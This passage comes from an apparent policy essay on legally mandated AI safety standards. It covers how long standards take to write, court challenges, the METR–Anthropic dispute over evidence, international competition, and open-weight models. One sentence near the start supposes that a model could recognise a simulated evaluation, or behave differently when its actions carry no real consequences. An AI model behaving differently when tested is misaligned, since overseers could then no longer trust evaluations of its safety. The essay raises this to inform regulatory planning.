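Governments could also write much of the standard before the law takes effect, as the UN forum did for driverless cars. Regulators could then do some of the work while legislators debate the law, though the total amount of work would be the same. An eight-year project that starts three years before the law takes effect would produce a standard five years after it.

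### Failures, courts and experts

Running more copies of a model may not reveal a slow-developing failure any sooner. If a model starts misbehaving only after a year in the same job, observers may need a year to see it. Researchers could simulate the year in less time, but the model might recognize the simulation or behave differently because its actions have no real consequences.

Litigation can add to the time a standard takes. Drug makers fought the FDA's trial rules in court until 1973, but they had to follow the rules for much of that time, so the lawsuits delayed certainty more than they delayed the standard. Carmakers, by contrast, won a year's extension in court. An AI rule would probably face lawsuits too, and a judge could suspend it while they continued.

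Agreement among experts may be the slowest part. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from automated AI research. METR (2026) reviewed it in May and said that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized the report's survey of employees' use of the model for, among other problems, its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR carried out a much longer investigation in the autumn, after which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

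That investigation gave METR internal benchmark scores, data on training and about 15 interviews, but researchers at both organisations were still unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. METR would not have been surprised by a true pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. The dispute was about how fast models were improving, which is easier to measure than whether they are aligned.

Experts also cannot settle a question if most of them cannot see the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) observes that companies still decide whether outside evaluators get access. A law could give evaluators a right to access and let confidential panels read what companies redact. Experts would then probably spend less time arguing about missing data, but just as much arguing about what the data mean.

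### Whether the rule would buy time

These calculations all assume that the mandate doesn't change the pace of AI progress. But it could delay the systems as well as create demand for evidence about them. Each "years late" figure in the mandate table is the delay needed for the standard to be ready when the systems arrive. With an eight-year lag and systems due in 2028, the mandate would have to delay them by seven years.

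A rule that applied only to public release would probably cause much less delay than that. The Indian Express attributes the acceleration METR found at Anthropic to unreleased models. The company could keep using them to build better ones while it waited for approval. It would lose revenue and eventually buy fewer chips, but investors might cover the loss if they expected approval. A rule that also covered training and internal use would delay the systems more directly, but officials would need to inspect data centres and monitor work that companies now keep secret.

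The delay also depends on developers in other countries. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. If the United States stopped advancing its models and China continued at the same pace, Chinese developers would catch up in about seven months. If the systems were due in 2028, the mandate would need to make up for a three-year lag with a two-year delay, more than three times as long as the American lead.

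Seven months may be too low an estimate of the time available. Companies that follow a leader can learn from its products and published research, so they might slow down once they had nobody to follow. Restrictions on selling them advanced chips could slow them further. But rivals might also spend more if they saw a chance to take the lead. The United States and China would gain much more time through an agreement than either could alone, if each could check whether the other was complying.

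Models that anyone can download also limit what a country's rule can do. Epoch AI estimates that the best of these have trailed the leading closed models by four months on average since January 2026. A country that blocks its own companies' releases cannot recall a foreign model from its citizens' computers. To stop new foreign models, the rule would have to cover their developers before release, and many of those developers are in China.

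The government would also have to keep the rule in force while companies and voters complained about the cost. Officials relaxed both car rules under such pressure. A similar concession for AI could allow a dangerous product onto the market for the first time, which neither of those concessions did. A 20-year halt would have to last through five American presidential terms. Tegmark has said he would accept a wait that long, but most legislators have not been willing to vote for even a short one.

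Researchers also need money to use the time well, and the gain-of-function pause came with almost no funding for measuring laboratory errors. An AI rule could avoid this by making developers pay into a research fund while their models were on hold. Verification researchers would then have steady funding during the delay, and developers would have a financial reason to want the research finished.
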